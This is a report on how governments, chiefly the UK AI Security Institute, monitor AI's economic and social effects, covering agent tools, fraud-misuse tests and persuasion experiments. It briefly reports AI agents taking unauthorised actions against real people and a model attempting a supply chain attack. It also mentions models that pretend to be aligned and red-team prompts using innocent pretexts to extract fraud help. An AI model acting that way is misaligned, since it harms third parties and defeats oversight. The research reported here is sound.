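# Government monitoring of AI's economic and social effects

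## What governments monitor and why well-behaved AI could still need it

In government monitoring of the economic and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), or *effect monitoring* for short, state bodies study how AI affects people, firms and institutions once it is in use. Statistical offices ask businesses whether they have adopted AI. Economists compare its spread with payroll records, and government researchers run experiments on how far a chatbot can change people's minds or make them depend on it. Effect monitoring differs from *model testing*, in which a company or a state institute examines an AI model itself, usually before or near release, for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour.

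The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four things state testers should look for: abilities that would help a criminal or a weapon-maker, harms to society such as manipulation and biased output, safeguards that a determined user can break, and signs that a system could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

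Suppose a company builds a chatbot that passes every test of this kind, and a call centre buys it. Ten agents can now handle the calls that used to need fourteen, so the manager stops replacing people who leave. Nobody loses their job and the chatbot never gives a wrong answer, but four people who would have found work there do not. Some people who use the same chatbot at home start talking to it every night and cannot cut down. They have developed *emotional dependence*, which is reliance on an AI system for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce or that harms the user.

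A tester with access only to the model could hardly have foreseen either outcome. The manager, wages and the number of customers who call all affect the hiring, and the dependence builds up over months in only some users.

The example is invented, but researchers have looked for effects like both of those it describes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a multinational review of the scientific evidence, found no significant effect of AI on overall employment so far. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it noted possible effects on junior workers in jobs such as software engineering and customer service, and put the number of AI companion app users in the tens of millions. The report classes these matters as "systemic risks", separate from malfunctions such as fabricated information or faulty code, according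 to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. The UK government put psychological harm on its list for testers, but expected them to study it partly after release, from usage data and incident reports. Much of the other work done after release is also about the system itself. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews such monitoring for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops. It covers whether a system still works as intended, stays online and resists attack, and leaves out adoption, diffusion and wider economic trends to keep the scope manageable.

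Logs of AI incidents are not enough, because a harm can be spread across thousands of people and be invisible in any one of them. For example, nobody files an incident report when a call centre uses AI instead of advertising a vacancy.

### Terms

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies over time. The *adoption rate* measures that spread at a given time, as the share of firms or people who say they use AI. It depends on the question, the period and the unit counted. In an economy of 100 firms where only the ten largest use AI and those ten employ 60% of all workers, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but 60% of workers have an employer that uses AI. Asking about use in the last two weeks also tends to give a lower figure than asking about the last year.

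*AI exposure* is a score for an occupation, based on how many of its tasks AI could do or how many of them researchers already see it doing. The score does not show whether an employer uses AI, so the finding above about junior workers concerns occupations that AI could affect, not necessarily employers that had bought it.

*Displacement* is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does work that people did. It can happen without layoffs, as it did at the call centre. It can be hard to tell whether AI caused a loss. If the call centre had lost a big client in the same month, its hiring would have fallen anyway.

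*Administrative data* are records that a state already holds for other purposes, such as tax, payroll or unemployment claims. They cover very large numbers of people without a new questionnaire. But a payroll record that shows the month a worker left doesn't show whether a chatbot took over the work, so an economist has to link it to another source on AI use.

### If alignment proved easy

The call centre's chatbot did what its developer intended. *Alignment* is the task of making AI systems behave that way, and opinions differ widely on how hard it will be for systems much more capable than today's. An *easy-alignment world* is one where ordinary effort by developers is enough to make advanced AI reliably do what they intend.

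Anthropic, a company that builds such systems, describes a version of this scenario in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the future into three cases according to how difficult safe AI turns out to be. In the optimistic case, the closest to an easy-alignment world, existing methods are largely sufficient and catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. Anthropic named two such methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, while in Constitutional AI much of the feedback comes from an AI system applying a written set of principles. In the intermediate case a large scientific effort can solve the problem, and in the pessimistic case nobody can. Anthropic called a wide range of scenarios plausible and did not predict the optimistic one.

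In the optimistic case, where catastrophic AI failures are unlikely, Anthropic still expected toxic output and deliberate misuse to persist, along with harms from widespread automation and from shifts in power between countries. It called this last kind of risk "structural" and thought such risks would probably be among the largest remaining. It wrote that it might then put some of its own effort into helping policymakers deal with them.

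Alignment, as used here, means that a system does what its developer intends. If the developer wants to sell a cheap way of answering calls, an aligned system can reduce the number of agents a call centre needs. An aligned companion app can likewise keep people returning every day, as its developer intends, even when some of them would rather stop. Better alignment might speed up such effects, since firms will more readily hand work to a system they can rely on.

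The need for measurement does not by itself show that governments should do it; that requires a separate argument. Anthropic named AI laboratories and third parties, such as universities and civil society, for the research needed in the optimistic scenario.

It would also be hard to know if alignment had turned out to be easy. Anthropic pointed out that a model which appears aligned on very hard tests could belong to the optimistic case or to one of the most pessimistic, in which the model is only pretending to be aligned. Good test results would therefore be weak grounds for giving up testing. The evidence from 2026 does not show that alignment is easy. That September, Anthropic reported misaligned behaviour in its models, and its pre-release auditing had not warned of behaviour that severe.

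### Two proposals for state monitoring

The case for government monitoring of AI predates ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that states track AI research, deployment and impacts. (Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI company.) The paper argued that companies were releasing AI faster than officials could learn about it, and that governments were making do with occasional meetings of experts. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had no comparable measures for AI.

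Whittlestone and Clark distinguished *measurement*, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from *monitoring*, which means repeating the measurement to detect changes. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Each study was a single audit, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results to be produced continuously.

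That illustration is a form of model testing, applied to products already on sale. The full proposal is much broader than effect monitoring. Of the eight pilot projects that Whittlestone and Clark suggested, three are clearly effect monitoring: tracking where AI takes on economically important tasks, recording concrete cases of harm across a country, and following adoption or spending by sector. The others include holding competitions to measure technical progress, analyzing research publications, and monitoring who controls the talent, data and computing power.

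They wanted governments to keep the core of the work in-house, partly because this would train public servants to understand the technology and advise other departments. They feared that a measurement body could end up with no connection to the people making policy, so they recommended starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy AI that harmed third parties while officials lacked the tools to respond, and surprised lawmakers would legislate in haste. They also predicted that private money would pay for the measurements governments had not made and shape them to commercial ends. This last prediction has partly come true, since AI companies now produce some of the main evidence on how people use AI. Anthropic, for example, analyses conversations with its models using a tool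 called Clio. This does not establish whether commercial interests have distorted the evidence. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers warned that their findings may not carry over to other AI systems, and that chat data do not directly reveal the full effects on society.

Three years later a second proposal concentrated on what happens after release. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argued that governments should link three kinds of information:

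- **Model integration and usage:** which applications and industries build on which AI models.
- **Application usage:** what people do with those applications, from logs, user feedback or field tests.
- **Impacts and incidents:** what follows for people and society, from incident reports, surveys of the people affected, and indicators such as employment rates.

The paper uses recruitment as an example of why the links matter. Usage data might show that many companies screen CVs with the same few AI systems. A bias in one of those systems would then disadvantage the same applicants at one employer after another, and a check on any single company would miss this. In the paper, "interconnected" also means that the findings should feed into particular remedies.

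Their model for this is drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration follows a drug's effects across the population after it goes on sale, and links them to what individual doctors observe. It can then require a new warning label or, in extreme cases, withdraw the drug. Stein and colleagues acknowledged that such systems have limits. They noted that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard corrective action follows.

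The comparison with drug monitoring fits emotional dependence on AI better than it fits lost job openings. A doctor usually knows which drug a patient took, and emotional dependence similarly involves an identifiable user of an identifiable product. Someone who never gets an interview does not know whether a chatbot had anything to do with it, and a warning label on the chatbot would not bring the vacancy back.

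Stein and colleagues also drew up a list of data that governments could start to request. One item from each of their three groups gives the flavour:

| Data point | What a government could learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of AI use by industry code | Whether a critical sector relies too heavily on AI, or on a few suppliers | Competitors could see gaps in the market |
| Anonymised chat logs, shared with the user's consent | Whether users over-rely on AI, and where safeguards fail | Privacy; people who know they are sharing may not be typical |
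| Declined requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse if they must report it |

None of these is a measure of jobs. For that, the paper suggested using economic statistics, which governments already collect, to compare regions with different levels of AI use. This would be a start, although regions that adopt AI quickly probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

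Who holds usage data depends on how a product reaches its users. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the application, so one company holds most of the data. Duolingo's language-learning app runs on an OpenAI model, so usage data reach both the app's developer and the model's host. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so there may be no company that governments can ask for the data.

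Stein and colleagues named four obstacles. The first is privacy, because people type personal matters into chatbots. Researchers therefore need either users who volunteer their conversations or techniques that extract statistics without exposing anyone. The second is cost and independence. Somebody has to pay for monitoring, and industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, a known problem in follow-up studies of medicines. The third is misuse, because attackers can learn from a detailed account of how an AI system failed. The fourth is commercial secrecy. Figures on where AI is spreading are valuable to rivals, but where regulators have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety.

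Most of these obstacles arise when governments ask AI companies for information. Whittlestone and Clark avoided much of the difficulty by limiting governments to what an ordinary customer could see. A state can also survey employers or use its own payroll records, but it then learns much less about what the AI was doing. Public sources are another option. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein 2026), written after Stein joined AISI, classified 177,436 published tools that let AI systems act on other software.

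Governments can ask companies for data or compel them to provide it. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the most willing companies will supply most of the information, which makes the data unrepresentative. Compulsion usually requires a law. In the UK, the Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the Office for National Statistics oblige businesses to answer surveys.

Parts of this programme now exist in the UK, the US and Denmark as business surveys, counts of layoffs, studies of employment records, experiments on volunteers and attempts to obtain company data. They differ a good deal in what they can detect and in how much they require knowledge of AI rather than ordinary statistical skill. Both differences are relevant to whether, if AI proved easy to align, measuring its effects would be a better reason to spend public money on technical experts than testing the models.

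## The UK AI Security Institute's societal resilience team

AISI tested AI models before it began monitoring their effects. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, making the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. Its job was "testing the safety of emerging types of AI", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It had no power to regulate companies or make policy, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Its subjects included effects on society from the start, and in early 2024 it hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead that work.

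The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The trade press saw the change as narrowing the institute's work, and Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute was giving up its work on bias and free speech.

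In May 2025 AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed "societal resilience" among six risk areas and called it a new activity for that year. AISI wrote that nobody clearly knew how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast they would adopt it, or how well UK society would cope. It planned to combine usage statistics with interviews, case studies and field observation.

In AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, published on 24 July 2025, the team set out three tests for choosing risks. Current or near-term frontier AI (the most advanced systems) must make the risk possible, the harm must be serious, and the team must believe it can track the harm and do something about it. A large harm can fail the last test if nobody has found a way to measure it.

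Four priorities came out of these tests:

- Critical overreliance, where the people who run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications lean so heavily on AI that its errors cause accidents or widespread failures.
- Emotional dependence, especially among young and vulnerable people who use AI companions.
- Fraud and crime, where AI makes scams more convincing and lets criminals run more of them.
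- Financial instability, where many AI agents making connected decisions in the same markets cause a crash or a shortage of cash.

Most of these could happen even if alignment turns out to be easy. If a thousand trading agents all sell on the same afternoon, the market falls, although each agent followed its owner's instructions. A grid operator that depends on an AI system can lose the ability to run the grid when the system goes offline, even if the system did what its developer intended.

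The team divides its work into four steps. It maps who uses frontier AI and for what, including uses that employers have not approved. It measures which groups and systems are most vulnerable, and how harm to individuals could turn into a wider crisis. It builds indicators to track the risks over time, and it tests remedies, from technical safeguards to policy changes. Most of the monitoring it has published so far is part of the mapping step.

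### The study of AI agent tools

The largest example is the count of 177,436 agent tools that Stein completed in early 2026 and AISI released that March. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps on a user's behalf, while a chatbot only replies. An agent needs *tools* to affect anything outside the conversation. These are functions it can call, such as one that reads a calendar or one that sends an email. Since November 2024, developers have been able to package tools in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An *MCP server* is a small program that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. Developers publish many of these servers openly, so anyone can see what people are equipping agents to do.

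Stein argues that this material is worth watching because it appears early. For example, somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server on 5 December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025 respectively.

Stein searched GitHub, the main code-sharing website, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which users give to mark their interest. He added servers from a registry called Smithery and checked the result against two popular lists, which produced 73,338 candidates. He then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools, which left 19,388. He used descriptions from 1 October 2025 for servers created before that date and from 1 February 2026 for newer ones, so the study does not track changes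 in any single server.

The same language model recorded whether each tool lets an agent perceive something (search for tickets), reason about it (analyse a research question) or act (send cryptocurrency). It also recorded whether the tool is narrow, like a link to one company's database, or general, like control of a web browser. It then matched each tool to a kind of work in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and tasks. To rate the stakes of that work, Stein used an O\*NET survey that asks workers how much their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money.

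To check the model's labels, fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, and 78% of the time on the kind of work. Some of this agreement could be chance, especially if most tools get the same label. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for perception, reasoning and action, but only about 0.3 for both the kind of work and whether a tool is narrow or general. Stein's findings about action are therefore better supported than those about general-purpose tools.

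These are the main trends:

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
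| New servers built with visible AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only about 5% of downloads. Computing and mathematical jobs make up roughly 1.8% of the world's workforce, so the study covers a small part of the economy in detail and little of the rest.

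Registered companies such as PayPal and Google published fewer than 5% of the tools, but their servers accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The share of action tools rose even faster among these official servers, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists' experiments are less likely to explain the trend.

Most action tools support occupations with medium stakes, such as running computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to help with lower-stakes tasks. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than expected for its stakes. Many of the payment servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse. AISI built the monitor with the Bank of England, and it relates directly to the team's fourth priority.

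### Why a published tool is only a proxy

Published tools may go unused, so Stein used download counts from NPM and PyPI, the two main sites that distribute such packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to these counts.

Downloads measure installations, so they can be a poor guide to how much work an agent does. A programmer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, while one who installs a server once and uses it all year adds only one. Someone who switches on a ready-made connector inside a chatbot adds none. Stein warned that the figures might mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what firms rely on in routine work.

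Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, because the download data cover whole servers. If a server bundles nine tools that edit files with one that reads them, each installation adds nine action uses and one perception use, even if the agent only ever reads. Some of the rise in the share of action tools from 27% to 65% could come from how developers bundle tools.

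Stein also checked the download counts against recorded use. Smithery publishes totals of how often people use the servers it lists, including ones that run remotely and need no download. IT tools made up most of both measures, with 80% of uses and 90% of downloads, so downloads overstate programmers' share.

The method will probably get worse with time, because as agents work more through general tools, it becomes harder to tell from a list of tools which industries they have entered. A payment tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser could be ordering groceries or filling in a tax return. AI systems already help to write most new servers, and Stein expects the method to stop working altogether if agents start building their own tools as they need them. One replacement he suggests is to track *skills*, which are written workflows that agents follow to do a particular job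 with general tools.

Even a perfect count of tools would leave out a lot about the effects that concern most people. Download records give a country for 528 of the servers with action tools, and about half of those downloads came from the United States. The records do not identify employers or occupations. If a call centre installed a customer-service tool and stopped hiring, the study would at most record the installation. Stein recommends tool monitoring for early, exploratory questions, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data.

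This work needs people who understand AI. Somebody had to know that the protocol existed, that its servers were public, and what an agent could do with each one. A statistical office that sends questionnaires to firms would have had no obvious reason to look at those servers.

### Grants and fraud tests

The institute had begun paying outsiders to study AI in use before the team published its plans. In April 2025 it awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each to 20 projects, or at most £4 million in total. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the institute received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice.

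One of the 20 grants went to Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London, for work on how workplaces can counter risks from AI. Another went to Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham, who is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, as other safety-critical industries do. Other projects study AI in hospitals, courts, telecoms networks and hazardous industries, or how automation affects operators' skills. Several are closer to computer science, including projects on running AI models securely and on how agents behave in games. None of the project titles mentions job losses or hiring. The programme mainly funded research on making AI safe in particular settings, and only a minority of the projects resemble monitoring of AI's effects.

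The team's work on fraud is also closely related to model testing. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) examined how much a criminal would gain from a chatbot. They wrote scripts for three crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive to make staff transfer money, and identity theft. Police and policy experts checked the scripts for realism. Each script has twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages from planning to avoiding detection and scaling up. Half of the scripts state the criminal purpose openly, while the others ask for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as research for a talk on security.

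Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 such prompts on 14 models. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer from 1 to 6 on whether a fraudster could use it directly and, separately, on whether it was more useful than an ordinary web search. On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Material that was at least ready to use appeared in 5.6% of answers. The models gave more help when the request had an innocent pretext than when it was open, but the help was still limited.

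The biggest differences were between models. "Uncensored" open-weight models, which someone has retrained to remove their refusals, gave ready-to-use answers 22.5% of the time. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* found that larger models, newer models, and models that could reason at length or search the web gave no more help than others. Easy alignment would not solve the problem of uncensored models, because even a developer that fully succeeds in training a model to refuse fraudsters cannot control what others do to it after releasing its weights.

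The framework tests only text, which is a serious gap when fraudsters can clone voices and faces. In the same month, February 2026, AISI announced a partnership with ElevenLabs on the security and social implications of voice AI. The framework's results also apply only to the models of that period. AISI has since reported that models' cyberattack abilities are growing faster than before, though carrying out cyberattacks is a different skill from writing letters for a romance scam.

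More fundamentally, the study measures the help a model gives someone posing as a criminal, so it cannot show whether fraud has risen or how much of it involves AI. Mai and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, noting that criminals hide what they do and that incident reports rarely name the model. AISI lists the paper under societal resilience, but by this report's definitions it is model testing.

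### What the Frontier AI Trends Report left out

In December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years' work. It covers what AI can do in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, how well safeguards hold, whether models could escape control, and how far open models lag behind closed ones. One chapter covers effects on society. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use", which is a fair description of most of the report but not of all of that chapter.

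In the chapter, AISI reported on how persuasive chatbots are, how many people turn to them for emotional support, and critical infrastructure. For the infrastructure part, it used an early version of the agent-tools count, which sorted more than 1,000 finance-related servers into five levels of autonomy. New servers increasingly let an agent carry out transactions instead of only reading data, with the sharpest change between June and July 2025.

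Unemployment does not appear, even as a short-term risk. AISI explained that its research combines technical testing with the study of real-world risk, which lets it identify effects "closely coupled with capability progress, as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The distinction makes some sense, because researchers can test which of two models changes more volunteers' minds but could not use a comparable experiment to measure how many vacancies a call centre decides not to advertise.

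The boundary is blurred, because a crash caused by trading agents would also be an economic effect that depends on thousands of decisions outside any one model, and financial instability is one of the team's four priorities. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 included "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market" among the risks to model. Two months later the team listed the labour market among the subjects it was interested in monitoring beyond its priorities, without explaining the lower rank. Leaving jobs to others makes sense if somebody else is studying them, but the UK AI Economics Institute, which now studies such effects, did not open until June 2026.

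### The balance of AISI's published work

The institute's blog gives a rough idea of where its effort goes. AISI published 41 posts between January and 26 October 2026. Two report research on how people use AI or what it does for them: the agent-tools study and a pilot, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, on whether AI makes workers more productive at common tasks. Most of the rest report tests of models, describe software for testing them, or announce partnerships and funding.

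Blog posts are an imperfect measure of effort, since a short notice counts as much as a year's research. AISI also keeps some sensitive work private, so ministers may see monitoring that the public does not. The count also depends on the period chosen, since two of the institute's largest studies of people, on persuasion and on how voters use chatbots, came out in late 2025. But the funding AISI has announced shows a similar pattern to the posts. In February 2026 it said that the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI do what people intend, had reached £27 million, including contributions from partners. That is almost seven times the maximum possible total for the 20 systemic safety grants.

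In 2026 the institute had reasons to concentrate on testing. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply chain attack. In another post that autumn, AISI described how it had tightened the security of its own tests.

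The blog lists no new study of AI use or its effects after March 2026. The team's main news since then is a partnership with Microsoft, announced on 5 May, which mostly concerns methods for evaluating dangerous abilities and safeguards. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, it will also include societal resilience research on how chatbots interact with users "in sensitive contexts". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the work in the same terms. AISI gave no method or timetable, and it did not say whether Microsoft would share records of real conversations, which would let the team observe use directly instead of inferring it from downloads.

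## Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers who cannot observe people's real conversations with chatbots can run experiments that measure how such conversations affect participants. AISI's researchers have done this mostly with political topics. Political persuasion by AI would still matter if alignment turned out to be easy, since a party could build an aligned chatbot to win over voters.

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Five of its ten authors worked at AISI. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 British political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participants counting repeats.

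### How to measure a change of mind

The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant was randomly assigned a political issue, rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Most then had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of that position. Conversations could last from two to ten exchanges and averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again.

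Ratings also change when people think about a question again, so comparing each person's two ratings would be misleading. A randomly chosen control group therefore gave both ratings without a persuasive conversation in between. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. If the control group ends at 52 and the other group at 61, the effect is 9 points before adjustment. Across all the versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points.

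An effect of 9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees.

According to *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), random assignment identifies the effect of assigning people to a given chatbot, but not the effect of what the chatbot then says to them. For example, participants who ask more questions will draw out more arguments, and they may be easier or harder to persuade in the first place. The evidence that the conversations changed opinions is therefore stronger than any evidence about which part of them did so.

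### What made the models more persuasive

The researchers varied scale, post-training, prompting and personalisation. Scale is the computing power used to train a model. Post-training is further training, done after a model has learned from a large body of text, that shapes how it behaves. Prompting means giving the model instructions for the conversation, and personalisation means giving it information about the person it is talking to.

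| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The post-training method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The system drafted at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

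A developer's ordinary post-training can increase persuasiveness more than a large increase in computing power. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The researchers would expect a hundredfold increase in computing power to add 3.2 points. Anyone using model size to track persuasiveness would have missed this increase.

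The fact-based prompt was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's own moral values and listening at length before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation never increased persuasion by more than one point, whether models were given only a participant's initial opinion and reasons or also their age, education and party. This is reassuring about microtargeting, at least in the form these models used.

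### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models made more claims. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims in total, and each additional one in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between versions.

An AI system with web search then rated every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, the researchers' threshold for accurate. To check the ratings, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages, and their scores correlated closely with the AI's, at 0.84. All of those messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the check supports the ratings of other models less strongly.

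What made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower than the older version's. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

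The researchers tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive by telling one model to use made-up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests another possible explanation for the link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy, that a model runs out of reliable facts. A chatbot that has to produce 25 facts about rail fares may have used up the reliable ones by the tenth.

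### Actions, human rivals and decay

Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so a follow-up study tested whether AI could persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models argued for eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

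The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Arguing with facts, the best way to change opinions, was the weakest of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The models mostly mobilised people who already sympathised. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that studies of opinion, which would include their own earlier work, may be a poor guide to behaviour. The lack of a correlation is not conclusive, though, because all eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16 to 24 points, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

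A second 2026 study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters were paid to prepare, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. After the researchers coached the debaters, the AI systems lost their lead only when they had to write at human speed and length. That restriction cut their checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, which fits the idea that the volume of information is what persuades people. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 21 pence more per person than a control group, and professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more.

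The participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship to whether they felt the other side had made things up.

The persuasive effects shrink over time. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate their opinions again, and 2,782 did. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. For the donations, no effect on a new decision was detectable after about four and a half months.

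### Voters who asked chatbots about politics

In all of these experiments, the chatbot had been told to persuade people. AISI has also studied the more ordinary case of voters looking for information. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them before the election to look into current affairs or political issues, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. In answer to another survey question, 9% named chatbots as a source of political information, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

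Most people who had used chatbots for politics (87%) found them accurate, but their opinions don't establish whether the chatbots were accurate. The researchers therefore ran a trial with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The researchers used the other two topics to measure how much ratings changed without research.

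Doing research with a chatbot or search made people believe true statements more and false ones less, widening the gap between the two by 0.26 points. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 as negligible. Because the range extends well beyond that, the trial cannot rule out a modest difference, up to about half the benefit of doing the research.

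Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may not have spread more misinformation because developers' safeguards are already good enough, though the trial did not test this. The task probably helped too, since participants were trying to find out what was true about much-discussed subjects and the chatbots had no instructions to push a view. The trial also compared chatbots with the internet, which has plenty of false claims of its own, so a chatbot can make mistakes and still do no more harm than the search results it replaces.

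In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to flatter the user's existing opinion or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version affected beliefs differently from ordinary GPT-4o. This trial tested a different question from the *Science* research, so the results do not conflict. It compared each version with another chatbot conversation on the same topic, and its main outcome was belief in factual statements. Users also already agreed with the randomly chosen side about half the time.

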